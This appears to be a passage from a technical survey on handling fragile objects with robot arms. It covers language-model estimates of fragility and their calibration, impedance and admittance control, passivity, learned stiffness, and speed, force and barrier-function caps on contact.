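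Descriptions of an object based on sight can still help once touch is available. In *ViTacPhys*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 describe objects from five images taken before contact. Using only these descriptions, their network chose the correct one of three mass classes 54% of the time. Using images and touch readings from the grasp instead, it reached 81%, and adding the descriptions raised this to 87.5%. The descriptions didn't improve its friction estimates.

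Language can also fail when the robot receives an instruction that names no force. In simulations of six vision-language-action models, Xu changed "milk" to "full carton of milk" in the instruction and raised the carton's mass from 32 to 309 g. Across 13 such tasks, most of the models lifted the heavier containers the same way as the lighter ones. One lifted them more slowly, but it also slowed down when the instruction said "empty". When the contents were visible, two models lifted heavier containers faster, whereas people lift them more slowly. Xu also found fragility among the hardest properties to read from the models' internal activations.

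An instruction is more useful if the system converts it into a target force. When a user asked Xie and colleagues' robot to "check" an avocado instead of picking it up, GPT-4 cut the target force to about an eighth. *VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives the policy a force that someone still has to choose, marked at each fingertip on an image of the goal. The hand gripped harder as the desired force increased, and it lifted an egg in 70% of trials.

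### Asking for a distribution

Suppose the model estimates that a cup can bear 60 N. That may be right for most cups but far too high for thin ones, which break at around 11 N. The expected-cost rule therefore needs the probability that this cup would break at each force the robot might use.

One approach is to ask a model for the uncertainty of its estimate. In *Phys2Real*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 for the centre of mass of a weighted block and the uncertainty of that estimate, five times for each of five images. The average estimate was about 2 cm too low. The answers had a standard deviation of only 0.9 cm, while the stated uncertainty averaged 1.4 cm. The spread of repeated answers measures a model's consistency, and it can be small even when the answers are wrong.

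Wang, Tian and colleagues then combined the visual estimate θ_v with an estimate θ_t from contact, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta_v/\sigma_v^2 + \theta_t/\sigma_t^2}{1/\sigma_v^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

The robot pushed the block to its target in 57% of trials when it combined the visual and contact estimates, 14% with the contact estimate alone, and 5% with the visual estimate alone. The formula for combining them assumes that both estimates are unbiased and both uncertainties are correct. If a model's reported uncertainty is half the true value, its estimate gets four times the weight it should.

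This method transfers poorly to strength, because gentle contact often reveals little about it and one error bar can't describe a mixture of sound and weak cups. It is better to ask which kinds of object could look like this one, such as sound stoneware, thin china or a cracked cup, and how probable each is. For each kind, the model should also estimate the forces by which 10%, 50% and 90% would break between the robot's finger pads. The builder can fit a Weibull distribution to each kind and add them up:

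$$P(S<F)=\sum_i p_i\,P_i(S<F)$$

Here p_i is the probability of kind i. For cracks that don't show, that probability should come from records of real cups.

### Checking the estimates on objects that break

Builders should check a language model's stated uncertainty before using it. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate statistics about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently improve the results. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time, and they argue that models neglect the tails of the distribution. Neither study covered breaking forces, but weak objects are in the lower tail, so the same error would be dangerous here. *When Do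 LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) recommends using the model's central estimate but letting data determine how much to trust it.

Collecting that data for strength requires breaking objects. The builder can take 99 objects like those the robot will handle and record the model's strength estimate for each. The robot then squeezes each one in its gripper until the object breaks, and the builder divides the actual breaking force by the estimate. If the fifth-smallest ratio is 0.3 and the model estimates that a new cup will break at 40 N, the force limit is 0.3 × 40, or 12 N.

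A new object's ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the fifth-smallest. This is a one-sided form of conformal prediction, which Hobor and colleagues used to bring most of their intervals close to 95% coverage. If an object survives the gripper's full force, the builder can record that force as a conservative estimate of its strength.

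A 1% limit also requires at least 99 objects, and with exactly 99, the result depends only on the smallest ratio. Breaking that many objects is expensive, which is partly why Park and colleagues calculate damage forces in simulation. Simulations could help with early checks, but the final check needs real objects.

The 5% figure is an average over objects like those tested. If every test cup was new, it doesn't apply to chipped cups in a home. Any limit set at a quantile could also let a small group of weak cups break, so the builder should test that group separately.

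### Lowering the limit more readily than raising it

A visible crack is strong evidence that a cup is weak, but seeing no crack is poor evidence that it is sound. Suppose 5% of cups are weak, with the same strengths as the thin cups in the earlier example, and dropping a cup is as bad as breaking it. A vision model flags 20% of the weak cups and 0.5% of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability that a cup is weak from 5% to 68%, which lowers the best of the three force limits from 10 N to 5 N. Without a flag, the probability falls only to 4.1%. It would have to fall below 3.7% for 20 N to be the best limit, so the best limit stays at 10 N.

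This asymmetry comes from the evidence, so the builder doesn't need to make the prior more pessimistic. It is another reason to start gently, along with the earlier point that breakage is irreversible.

One objection to caution is that the robot will drop heavy, sturdy objects, and the slips in the trials support it. When *Exp-Force* used stored examples, its forces were too low in 20% of grasps of cylinders and in none of the grasps of light, fragile objects. Slip correction doesn't help much if the robot is already carrying a heavy object above someone's foot.

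The builder can avoid much of this problem by keeping the force an object needs separate from the force it can bear. If an object looks heavy, the robot should start with a firmer grip, up to the force limit. If the object needs more force than that, the robot should support it from below or ask for help.

Sight can also justify a higher force limit if the builder has measured how reliable it is. Cast-iron pans, for example, are so rarely weak that reliably recognising one is enough to justify more force. For the cups, 20 N would become the better limit for an unflagged cup if the vision model flagged at least about 27% of the weak ones instead of 20%, with the same rate of false alarms.

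## Variable impedance control: setting the arm's stiffness and damping

Once the robot has a force limit, it has to touch the object without exceeding that limit. The robot rarely knows exactly where the surface is, and an error of a few millimetres can produce a large force. The size of that force depends on the arm's stiffness and damping, which the builder can set in software and change during a task.

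### How a position error becomes a force

Impedance control makes the robot's hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a target position. The motors push the hand with the force

$$F = K(x_d - x) + D(v_d - v)$$

where x_d and v_d are the target position and velocity, and x and v are the actual ones. K is the stiffness in newtons per metre, and D is the damping in newton-seconds per metre. The spring term pulls the hand towards the target, and the damping term stops it from oscillating on the way.

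Suppose a cup's wall is 5 mm closer than the robot estimated. The wall stops the finger 5 mm short of its target. With K = 2000 N/m, the finger presses with 10 N, which would break the cracked cup from the first section because the cup's limit was about 6 N. With K = 200 N/m, it presses with 1 N.

Low stiffness also makes it easier to stay within a narrow window of safe force. If each finger follows the equation above, the cracked cup's window of 3.7 to 6 N corresponds to a 1.2 mm range of target positions at 2000 N/m and an 11.5 mm range at 200 N/m.

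A soft object gives way too, so the arm and the object act as two springs in series. If the target is a distance d beyond the undeformed surface and the object has stiffness k, the steady force is

$$F = \frac{Kk}{K+k}\,d$$

In the previous section, GPT-4 estimated a paper cup's stiffness at 200 N/m. At that stiffness, a 5 mm error produces 0.9 N with the stiff arm and 0.5 N with the soft one. Against a ceramic wall of 100,000 N/m, the same error produces 9.8 N with the stiff arm and 1.0 N with the soft one. *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (2021) notes more generally that behaviour in contact depends on the ratio of the arm's stiffness to the object's. The arm's stiffness therefore matters most for hard objects, including brittle ones.

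The damping term also adds to the contact force, which is easy to overlook. To keep a hand with an effective mass m from oscillating, engineers often set D near 2√(mK), which for 3 kg is 49 N·s/m at the low stiffness and 155 N·s/m at the high one. If the target is still moving at 0.1 m/s when the wall stops the finger, damping adds 4.9 N even at the low stiffness. This raises the total from 1 N to 5.9 N, almost enough to break the cracked cup. Setting v_d to zero removes the extra force, but the hand then lags behind its target in free motion.

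### Why low stiffness does not limit force

A soft arm presses gently only while its target position stays close to the surface. At 200 N/m, a target 5 cm inside the cup produces the same 10 N as the stiff arm did at 5 mm.

This can easily happen with a learned policy. Many policies output velocities, which the controller adds up to get a target position. If an object blocks the hand and the policy keeps commanding motion, the target moves further and further into the object. Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, therefore limit the distance between hand and target to 5 cm. The greatest steady force is then

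$$F_{\max} = K\,e_{\max}$$

where e_max is the greatest distance allowed. For a force limit of 5 N, the target may lead the hand by 25 mm at 200 N/m but by only 2.5 mm at 2000 N/m.

The builder has to check what the controller's gain sets before using this formula. In Cufino and colleagues' controller, as in many others, the gain sets an acceleration, so the actual stiffness is the gain times the hand's effective mass, which changes with the arm's pose. A gain of 300 per second squared gives a stiffness of 600 N/m in a pose where the effective mass is 2 kg, and 1200 N/m in a pose where it is 4 kg. With a 5 cm lead, the greatest force is 30 N in the first pose and 60 N in the second.

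The formula also leaves out the first impact, which depends mainly on speed and effective mass and needs the separate caps described in the next section.

### Impedance, admittance and hybrid control

Impedance control turns an error in motion into a force. Admittance control does the reverse, turning a measured force into a motion (*Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation*, 2026). With a stiffness of K = 200 N/m, an admittance controller moves the hand back 5 mm under a steady push of 1 N. Hybrid force-position control regulates force in some directions and position in the others.

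| Method | What the robot measures | What it commands | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impedance | Position and velocity | Force, through the motor torques | Arms that accept torque commands |
| Admittance | Contact force | Position or velocity | Position-controlled arms with a force sensor |
| Hybrid | Contact force and position | Force in some directions, motion in others | Arms with a force sensor, on surfaces whose direction is known |

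The choice between impedance and admittance control often depends on which robot the builder already has. According to *Variable impedance control and learning* (2020), most available robots accept only position or velocity commands, which rules out impedance control. Admittance control works on these robots if the builder adds a force sensor, usually at the wrist, and it follows a path in free space more accurately than impedance control does. However, *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026) notes that without force or torque sensing in the joints, the arm yields only at the hand. The elbow would stay rigid if it hit a person.

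The object's stiffness also matters. *Identification of Compliant Contact Parameters and Admittance Force Modulation* (2020) cites a comparison in which admittance control suited soft surfaces better and impedance control suited stiff ones. When an arm under admittance control presses on a ceramic wall with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a position correction of 0.1 mm changes the force by 10 N, so a small delay in the sensor or the position controller can cause a large force error. An arm with torque control is therefore the better choice for glass and ceramics. If only a position-controlled arm is available, soft finger pads can lower the stiffness of the contact.

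Hybrid control is useful for wiping a plate, where the robot might press into the surface with 3 N while following a path along it. But if the plate slides away, the force controller will drive the hand forward to restore the 3 N until the hand hits something else. Hybrid control also requires the surface's orientation, which may be unknown when the object is hidden.

### From hand-tuned springs to learned stiffness

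Neville Hogan, an engineer at MIT, proposed impedance control in papers published in 1984 and 1985. The method controls the relation between motion and force, since a robot in contact can't control both independently. For years engineers chose the stiffness K and damping D by hand for each task.

In 2011 Buchli and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find how stiffness should vary over a movement. In 2019 Martín-Martín and colleagues made stiffness part of the policy's action, so the policy chose it at every step along with the motion. He and Deng (2026) report in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* that this approach sped up learning, saved energy and helped skills transfer between tasks.

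Imitation learning was harder to adapt, because a recording of a movement doesn't show how stiff the arm was. In an early solution from 2024, the operator switched between preset stiffness levels while demonstrating. Several systems from 2026 work out the stiffness automatically.

### Why raising stiffness in contact adds energy

Raising the stiffness during contact adds energy, a problem that a fixed stiffness doesn't have. A spring of stiffness K stretched by a distance e stores ½Ke² of energy. At 5 mm, that is 0.0025 J for 200 N/m and 0.025 J for 2000 N/m. If the controller switches from the lower stiffness to the higher one while the finger rests against the cup, the motors have to supply the 0.0225 J difference, although nothing has moved. That is enough to set a 3 kg hand moving at 12 cm/s.

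Repeated switching can feed in energy again and again until the hand bounces against the object. Engineers prevent this by making the controller passive, which means that nobody can draw more energy from it than it stored at the start plus what came in from outside. With a constant effective mass, the stored energy S changes at the rate

$$\dot S = F_{\text{ext}}\,\dot e - D\dot e^2 + \tfrac12 \dot K e^2$$

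where e is now the hand's position minus the target's and F_ext is the external force on the hand. Damping removes energy and rising stiffness adds it, so the controller stays passive if

$$\tfrac12 \dot K e^2 \le D\dot e^2$$

With an error of 5 mm changing at 1 cm/s and damping of 49 N·s/m, the stiffness may rise by at most 392 N/m per second. If the hand presses on the cup without moving, this limit is zero and the stiffness must not rise, though it may be lowered at any time.

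An energy tank relaxes this rule. It is a number in the controller's memory that grows as damping removes energy and shrinks as rising stiffness adds it. *A Passivity-based Approach for Variable Stiffness Control with Dynamical Systems* (2023) describes how the controller can draw on the tank for actions that would break the rule at that moment, while the total energy stays within bounds. When the tank runs low, the controller stops raising the stiffness.

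Cufino and colleagues started their tank at 3 J and set a minimum of 0.1 J. Their controller raised stiffness slowly, so the level never fell below 1.88 J and the tank never intervened. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) adds a limit on how fast energy may leave the tank, since a full tank could otherwise release all its energy at once.

Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, list further weaknesses of energy tanks: switching can make the arm jitter, the starting level needs careful tuning, and an empty tank blocks any stiffening that adds energy. Their own controller lowers the hand's effective mass as the stiffness rises, which removes kinetic energy to offset the energy going into the spring. It solves a small optimisation problem a thousand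 times a second to find changes that keep the arm passive. On a seven-joint arm moving along a repeating path, it followed a stiffness profile between 400 and 600 N/m, even while a person pushed the hand. It also followed the desired stiffness more closely than an energy tank or an earlier method that fixes the permitted stiffness changes in advance.

But lowering the hand's mass frees no energy when the hand isn't moving relative to its target, so this method can't stiffen a motionless grip either. It also needs a force measurement and an accurate model of the arm.

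None of these methods protects a fragile object by itself. A ceramic wall with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m stores only 0.00018 J when pressed with 6 N, the cracked cup's limit, so a 3 J tank holds more than 16,000 times the energy needed to reach that limit. Passivity prevents growing oscillations, but the force in the example still jumps from 1 N to 10 N when the stiffness rises, whether or not the tank can supply the added energy.

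A better remedy is to limit the spring's stretch, which *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) offers as an alternative to limiting the rate of stiffening. Before raising the stiffness from 200 to 2000 N/m, the controller can move the target back from 5 mm to 0.5 mm beyond the finger. The force is 1 N at both settings, but the stored energy falls from 0.0025 to 0.00025 J. This lets a robot touch a cup softly and then stiffen its arm to carry it.

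### Learning stiffness from demonstrations

A robot can estimate how stiff its arm should be from how much human demonstrations of the task vary. If people follow nearly the same path every time, the task probably needs precision and the arm should be stiff, but it can be soft if their paths differ.

Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *VIDP*, apply this idea to demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld gripper, without force sensors. They collected more than 300 for each of three tasks: putting a peg in a hole, fitting a band around a pulley and routing a cable around hooks. Their method has three steps:

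1. It lines the recordings up relative to landmarks such as the hole, so that a change in layout doesn't count as variation, and groups similar movements.
2. For each group and direction, it takes the inverse of the variance and rescales it linearly to the arm's stiffness range.
3. It trains a policy to output both motion and stiffness from camera images and the hand's position.

For example, if a spread of 2 mm maps to 1200 N/m and a spread of 10 mm to 400 N/m, a spread of 4 mm gives 575 N/m.

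With the peg, the policy kept the arm stiff sideways for alignment and softened it along the hole during insertion. It succeeded in 80% of 20 trials. An arm with a fixed stiffness of 1200 N/m succeeded equally often but produced much higher peak forces. With the cable, the policy succeeded in 75% of trials, while the arm with fixed high stiffness succeeded in none. That arm usually failed because it pulled too hard at the last hook.

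This stiffness depends on the phase of the task, not on how much force the object can bear. It may even be wrong for fragile objects. Someone setting down a wine glass is likely to move carefully and consistently, and the variance rule would stiffen the arm because of that consistency. Khalil and colleagues also report that their policy has trouble with contacts the camera can't see.

Takahashi, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Impedance Cloning*, object that variance doesn't measure the actual softness of a person's arm. They estimate the operator's own stiffness instead. The operator moves one robot arm, a second arm copies the movement, and the contact forces come back to the operator's hand. The method models the operator as a spring:

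$$f = K_{\text{eq}}(x_{\text{eq}} - x)$$

Here f is the force on the first arm, estimated from its motors, and x is its position. The operator's stiffness K_eq and intended position x_eq are both unknown, so one measurement can't determine them. The method assumes that they change slowly, keeps 1,000 candidate pairs and gives more weight to those that fit the measured forces over time. The estimated stiffness still varied by up to a factor of 1.6 among method settings that fit the forces about equally well.

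Takahashi and colleagues tested the result by raising a whiteboard above its height in the demonstration. The contact force rose by 0.13 N per centimetre, compared with 0.34 to 0.83 N for three fixed stiffness settings. A board 8 cm too high would add about 1 N instead of up to 6.6 N. When they lowered the board by 6 cm or more, the robot lost contact with it.

The robot also picked up and moved ten kinds of cup and similar containers, ten times each. It replayed a single demonstration made with one hard plastic cup and used no camera.

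| Container | Success with the operator's stiffness | With stiffness from variance | With fixed stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration cup | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| Tall ceramic cup | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Small paper cup | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Ink bottle | 40% | 70% | 0% |
| Glass cup | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All ten | 84% | 82% | 74% |

The totals for the two variable methods don't differ significantly, although the variance method needed ten demonstrations instead of one. The gains came mostly from containers that were a different size from the demonstration cup. The fixed setting did better on that cup. A trial counted as a success if the robot delivered the container without dropping it, so the test doesn't show whether the robot dented any of the paper cups.

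The operator's stiffness can reflect only the fragility that the operator had in mind during the demonstration. If the operator handled a sturdy cup firmly, the robot will handle a cracked one the same way. A builder could ask operators to treat every cup as if it might be cracked. The robot would then handle all of them gently, but a cup could slip if the grip was too light.

### Learning to work under a given force limit

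He and Deng's policy takes a force limit as an input, so it could use the limit from the earlier sections directly. They trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation to push a peg into a hole tilted by 17°, with limits between 6.5 and 9 N and friction that the policy couldn't observe directly. At each step the policy outputs small position corrections, a speed of advance and a stiffness gain. A separate program then keeps the gain within a permitted range.

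A trial succeeded only if the peg went in and the force along the hole never exceeded the limit. The policy succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed gain in the middle of the permitted range. When friction was high and the limit was at most 7.5 N, the policy succeeded in 72.3% of trials and the fixed-gain controller in 19.3%.

The policy responded to a lower limit mainly by advancing more slowly. Its average gain barely changed, and replacing the gains it requested with a constant value, still subject to the permitted range, reduced performance only slightly. Gains in the study ranged only from 1400 to 1700, however, so the result is weak evidence of how a policy would behave if it could choose between 200 and 2000 N/m. It suggests that slowing down deserves as much attention as reducing the arm's stiffness.

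Giving the policy the force limit as an input helped most when the limit was low. At 6.5 N, the policy succeeded in 36.9% of trials, compared with 3.1% for a version without that input. Across all conditions, the difference was only about three percentage points and could be due to chance. A builder should therefore test a policy at the lowest limits it will be used with, because an average across conditions may not show whether it responds to them.

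The remaining failures are a concern for fragile objects. In about 11% of all trials, the policy inserted the peg but exceeded the force limit. At a limit of 5.5 N, below its training range, it never succeeded. In most of those trials it inserted the peg and exceeded the limit when it should have stopped. Making the contact 25% stiffer cut success to 32.5%. He and Deng state that their method guarantees the gains will stay in range but not that the force will stay under the limit, and that someone has to supply the limit for each material.

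Of these three ways to learn impedance, only this one has an input through which a belief about hidden fragility could change the robot's behaviour. It still needs a separate force cap and a rule for giving up.

### When the object resists

Some controllers change stiffness in response to contact, but they soften the arm in different directions. The Adaptive Compliance Policy (Hou et al., 2025) softens it along the direction of the measured force. In *Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use measured forces to infer where the hand would rest without contact, and soften the arm in directions that the task doesn't need. Without any training on pegs, their robot inserted round, square and star-shaped pegs every time. With fixed stiffness, its success rates were 100%, 13% and 0%, respectively.

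Other controllers stiffen the arm when it meets resistance. In *Imp-ACT* (Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues, 2026), the arm's stiffness starts at 200 N/m and can rise to 1000 N/m along the direction of motion, but stays at 200 N/m sideways. During demonstrations, the stiffness rises whenever the hand is more than 5 cm behind its target. The policy learns to predict that stiffness from images, hand position and measured force. When wiping a whiteboard, the arm reached an average peak force of 43 N, compared with 94 N for an arm fixed at 1000 N/m. When inserting a plug, it pushed sideways with 4.4 N instead of 11.9 N.

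*UniReflex* (2026) also raises stiffness as the mismatch between the operator's arm and the robot's grows. Cufino and colleagues' controller stiffens the hand along its direction of travel if it moves at less than a quarter of its commanded speed for 0.4 seconds, and keeps it stiff until it moves again. This raised success in unscrewing caps and pushing parts along a rail from 52% to 90%.

That response is right for a tight cap but could be disastrous with a hidden object. Suppose a robot pushing a curtain aside meets a child behind it. The hand slows, and the controller raises the stiffness as it would for friction. With the 2000 N/m of extra stiffness and the 5 cm lead that Cufino and colleagues allow, the added push could reach 100 N. They say their controller doesn't support tasks with unexpected obstacles or tasks where the arm should soften as forces rise. Zanetti and colleagues' rule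 is milder, but at 200 N/m a 5 cm error already produces 10 N before any stiffening.

Softening in response to force is the safer default when the robot doesn't know what it is touching. But the robot can't reliably judge fragility from force alone, since a cracked cup can resist just as a sound one does until it breaks. A robot that has to push through resistance should do so only after other evidence, such as a reliable identification of the object, has justified a higher force limit.

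### What softness costs in accuracy

A soft arm yields to every load, including those it should resist. When lifting the 300 g cup, an arm with a stiffness of 200 N/m sags by 15 mm, and one with a stiffness of 2000 N/m sags by 1.5 mm. The controller can add an upward force equal to the cup's weight, but if it misjudges the mass by 100 g, the soft arm is still off by 5 mm.

Khalil and colleagues compared a variable arm with arms fixed at 400 N/m (soft) and 1200 N/m (stiff), running 20 trials per entry. Zanetti and colleagues made the same comparison with fixed settings of 200 and 1000 N/m, running 25 trials per entry.

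| Task | Study | Soft arm | Stiff arm | Variable stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | Khalil and colleagues | 15% | 80% | 80% |
| Band around pulley | Khalil and colleagues | 40% | 35% | 70% |
| Cable around hooks | Khalil and colleagues | 60% | 0% | 75% |
| Wiping a board | Zanetti and colleagues | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Inserting a plug | Zanetti and colleagues | 60% | 72% | 76% |

The soft arm did worst when the robot had to line up two hard parts. It was also slower, taking 25.6 seconds to wipe the board, while the stiff arm took 16.9. Even in successful cable trials, its average error was 10.4 mm, compared with 8.7 mm with variable stiffness. In the failed trials it often hit the base that held the hooks, so softness can cause collisions even though it is meant to make them harmless.

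A soft arm does not always press more gently, either. When inserting the plug, the soft arm reached an average peak force of 31 N, compared with 23 N for the variable arm, probably because it pushed the plug in at a worse angle. Liu, Kawaharazuka and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Continuous Manifold-Decomposed Impedance Retargeting for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning* that lowering all gains together can weaken both the robot's progress and its support of the object.

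The builder can avoid much of this drawback by setting the stiffness separately in each direction. In directions where the hand may run into something, the maximum stiffness is the force limit divided by the likely position error. With a 5 N limit and a 5 mm error, that is 1000 N/m. In directions where the arm carries a load, the minimum stiffness is the load divided by the allowable error. Holding the 300 g cup to within 5 mm takes about 590 N/m vertically, unless the controller compensates for the weight.

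When the robot puts the cup down, both bounds apply to the vertical direction, and any stiffness from 590 to 1000 N/m satisfies them. If the cup may be cracked at the base and can bear only 2 N there beyond its own weight, the upper bound falls to 400 N/m and no stiffness satisfies both. The robot then needs a smaller position error, which it can get by lowering the cup slowly until it detects contact with the table and resetting the target to that height.

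## Speed, force and energy caps that hold whatever the policy commands

Even a soft arm can hit hard if a learned policy commands a fast approach. The builder therefore needs caps on force, speed and energy that hardware or low-level software enforces whatever the policy commands.

### The first impact

Suppose a hand of mass m moving at speed v hits an object that can't move. The contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, and the hand stops when the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy:

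$$\tfrac12 mv^2 = \tfrac12 kx^2$$

The spring is then compressed by x = v√(m/k). The force is kx, so the peak is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{km}$$

If a 1 kg hand makes contact at 0.1 m/s and the contact stiffness is 10,000 N/m, the peak force is 10 N, enough to break the cracked cup, whose limit is about 6 N. At 0.01 m/s, the peak is 1 N. Halving the speed halves the peak force, as does reducing the hand's mass to a quarter.

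The stiffness k includes everything between the hand's mass and the object's support. A bare metal finger hitting a ceramic wall at 0.1 m/s would produce 32 N if the wall's stiffness is 100,000 N/m. Adding a finger pad with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m reduces this to about 10 N.

An object that can slide away receives less force. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the case of two bodies that are both free to move, where m becomes m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). For a 1 kg hand and a free 300 g cup, m is 0.23 kg, and the peak force at 0.1 m/s falls from 10 N to 4.8 N. But the cup may be against a wall or another dish, so the builder should use the higher figure unless the robot can see that nothing is behind the cup.

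The hand's mass is harder to determine than the cup's because the relevant figure is the effective mass in the direction of travel, including whatever the hand is carrying. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, estimates it as half the arm's moving mass plus the load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 1 kg load would count as 9 kg, which gives three times the peak force of a 1 kg hand. Zanella and colleagues recommend calculating the effective mass from a model of the arm instead, because the ISO estimate is often too high but in some poses too low.

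### What a reaction delay adds

A robot needs time to detect contact and stop advancing its target position. If this takes 50 ms at 0.1 m/s, the target position moves another 5 mm, and an arm with a stiffness of 1000 N/m pushes with an extra 5 N.

A faster reaction reduces this push but may not reduce the first peak in force. With a mass of 1 kg and a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the force peaks about 16 ms after the finger touches the object, so a robot that takes 50 ms to react can reduce that peak only by approaching more slowly.

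### From a force limit to an approach speed

The builder can work backwards from the force limit to a safe speed. The impact contributes v√(km), and the delay contributes Kvt, where K is the arm's stiffness and t is the delay. The arm's damping D adds up to Dv while the target keeps moving, as the previous section explained. Adding these contributions and solving for v gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{km} + Kt + D}$$

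For a 1 kg hand, a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, an arm stiffness of 1000 N/m and a 50 ms delay, the three terms are 100, 50 and 63 N·s/m. A 5 N force limit then allows a speed of 23 mm/s, and a 2 N limit allows 9 mm/s. These speeds are somewhat cautious because the three contributions don't peak at the same moment.

By the same formula, halving the delay raises the permitted speed by only 13%. Lowering the arm's stiffness to 200 N/m raises it by about half, to 36 mm/s, because the damping falls too.

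The robot has to move this slowly only where it might touch something. If it knows the cup's position to within 5 mm either way, the slow zone is 10 mm long and takes less than half a second to cross. When the robot pushes a curtain aside, the whole path is a slow zone, and 50 cm at 23 mm/s takes 21 seconds. Builders who find that unacceptable can pad the hand, make it lighter or find out what is behind the curtain, but a better policy alone won't make a faster push safe.

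### Clamps, rate limits and predictive control

A force clamp limits the commanded force to a set value. Suppose a policy places its target 5 cm inside the cup and the arm's stiffness is 2000 N/m. The controller would push with 100 N, but a 5 N clamp limits the push to 5 N. The clamp should exclude the force that holds up the arm's own weight, or the arm will sag. It also doesn't reduce the momentum of a hand that is already moving, so the 10 N impact at 0.1 m/s remains.

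A rate limit restricts how fast the commanded force may rise. At 20 N/s, the command rises by only 1 N during a 50 ms delay, which gives the robot a chance to detect that an object is yielding. The limit should apply only to increases, so that the robot can let go at once when it has to.

A predictive controller predicts the results of possible command sequences over the next fraction of a second, chooses the best one that respects the limits, carries out its first step and repeats the process. It can therefore brake before the hand reaches a surface if it has a good estimate of where the surface is. Zhang and colleagues note that designers may make the limits hard or soft. A soft limit only penalises a breach, so it doesn't count as a cap.

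### A safety filter written out

A safety filter is a program that checks each command and, if the command would break a stated limit, makes the smallest change that keeps the robot within it. Most commands pass through unchanged. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, which makes it attractive for large neural networks that nobody can verify by inspection.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For a force cap, h is the remaining margin, F_max − F. In the version that Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, apply to contact forces, each step may use up no more than a fixed share a of that margin:

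$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-a)\,h$$

If the object behaves like a spring of stiffness k, moving the hand forward at speed v for a time Δt raises the force by kvΔt. The condition then becomes a speed limit:

$$v \le \frac{a\,(F_{\max}-F)}{k\,\Delta t}$$

With a 5 N cap, a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, steps of 1 ms and a = 0.05, the hand may advance at up to 15 mm/s when the finger presses with 2 N. The limit falls to 2.5 mm/s at 4.5 N, and at 5 N the hand must stop. At 2 N, the filter leaves a command of 10 mm/s unchanged and reduces a command of 50 mm/s to 15 mm/s.

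When a robot has several joints and limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's. *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) describes this general form of the filter for an arm that takes velocity commands.

The calculation assumes that the arm responds immediately. If the command takes 10 ms to act, the hand keeps moving for ten steps at a speed based on an old force reading and may use up half the margin instead of 5%. If the object were more than twice as stiff as the filter is set for, the force would then exceed the cap. One remedy is to tighten the limit by the arm's worst tracking error. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) accounts for that error in a filter that keeps a heavy machine's arm away from walls and ceilings.

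### Why contact weakens the guarantee

Until the finger touches the cup, the force stays at zero however fast the hand moves, so a filter that models this correctly won't slow the hand down. On contact, the stiffness jumps from zero to 10,000 N/m, and the force from a 1 kg hand arriving at 0.1 m/s reaches 10 N even if the filter reacts perfectly from then on. The builder should therefore also apply the approach speed limit from the earlier formula wherever contact is possible.

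Contact causes this difficulty for other filters too. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion switch abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, so a single barrier function often stops being valid when the contact changes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also finds that the difficulty of modelling contact often limits these filters.

Lee and colleagues measured breaches of contact-force caps in simulations of four systems, including a pusher sliding an object and a hopping robot. Without a filter, forces exceeded their caps by 8 to 33%. A standard barrier filter cut the excess to less than 1%, but the force was still over the cap in 3 to 35% of time steps. The filter predicted the next force with a straight-line approximation, which was sometimes too low. Adding a safety margin based on the prediction errors in earlier simulated runs removed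 every breach.

These errors were small partly because the filter and the simulated world used the same contact model, which also smoothed out the jump at first touch. For real, abrupt contact, Lee and colleagues propose, but did not test, a further margin equal to the effective mass times the range of possible speeds after contact, divided by the length of a time step. For a 1 kg hand, a range of 0.1 m/s and a 10 ms step, this margin is 10 N, twice the 5 N cap. That would leave the filter no force to use, so the robot would again have to slow down first.

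A filter's safety guarantee depends on the stiffness, mass and delay assumed in its proof, so a builder should check those assumptions. When the robot can't tell how fragile an object is, the cap is also a guess. A filter that reliably limits force to 5 N can still let the robot break a cup that can bear only 3 N.

Two layers of caps suit a robot that handles many kinds of objects. The first is fixed in the motor electronics or the lowest level of software, and no program can change it during operation. The second is adjustable and follows the force limit for the current object. The policy should be able to lower the adjustable cap but not raise it.

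### Harmless plans and harmless contact

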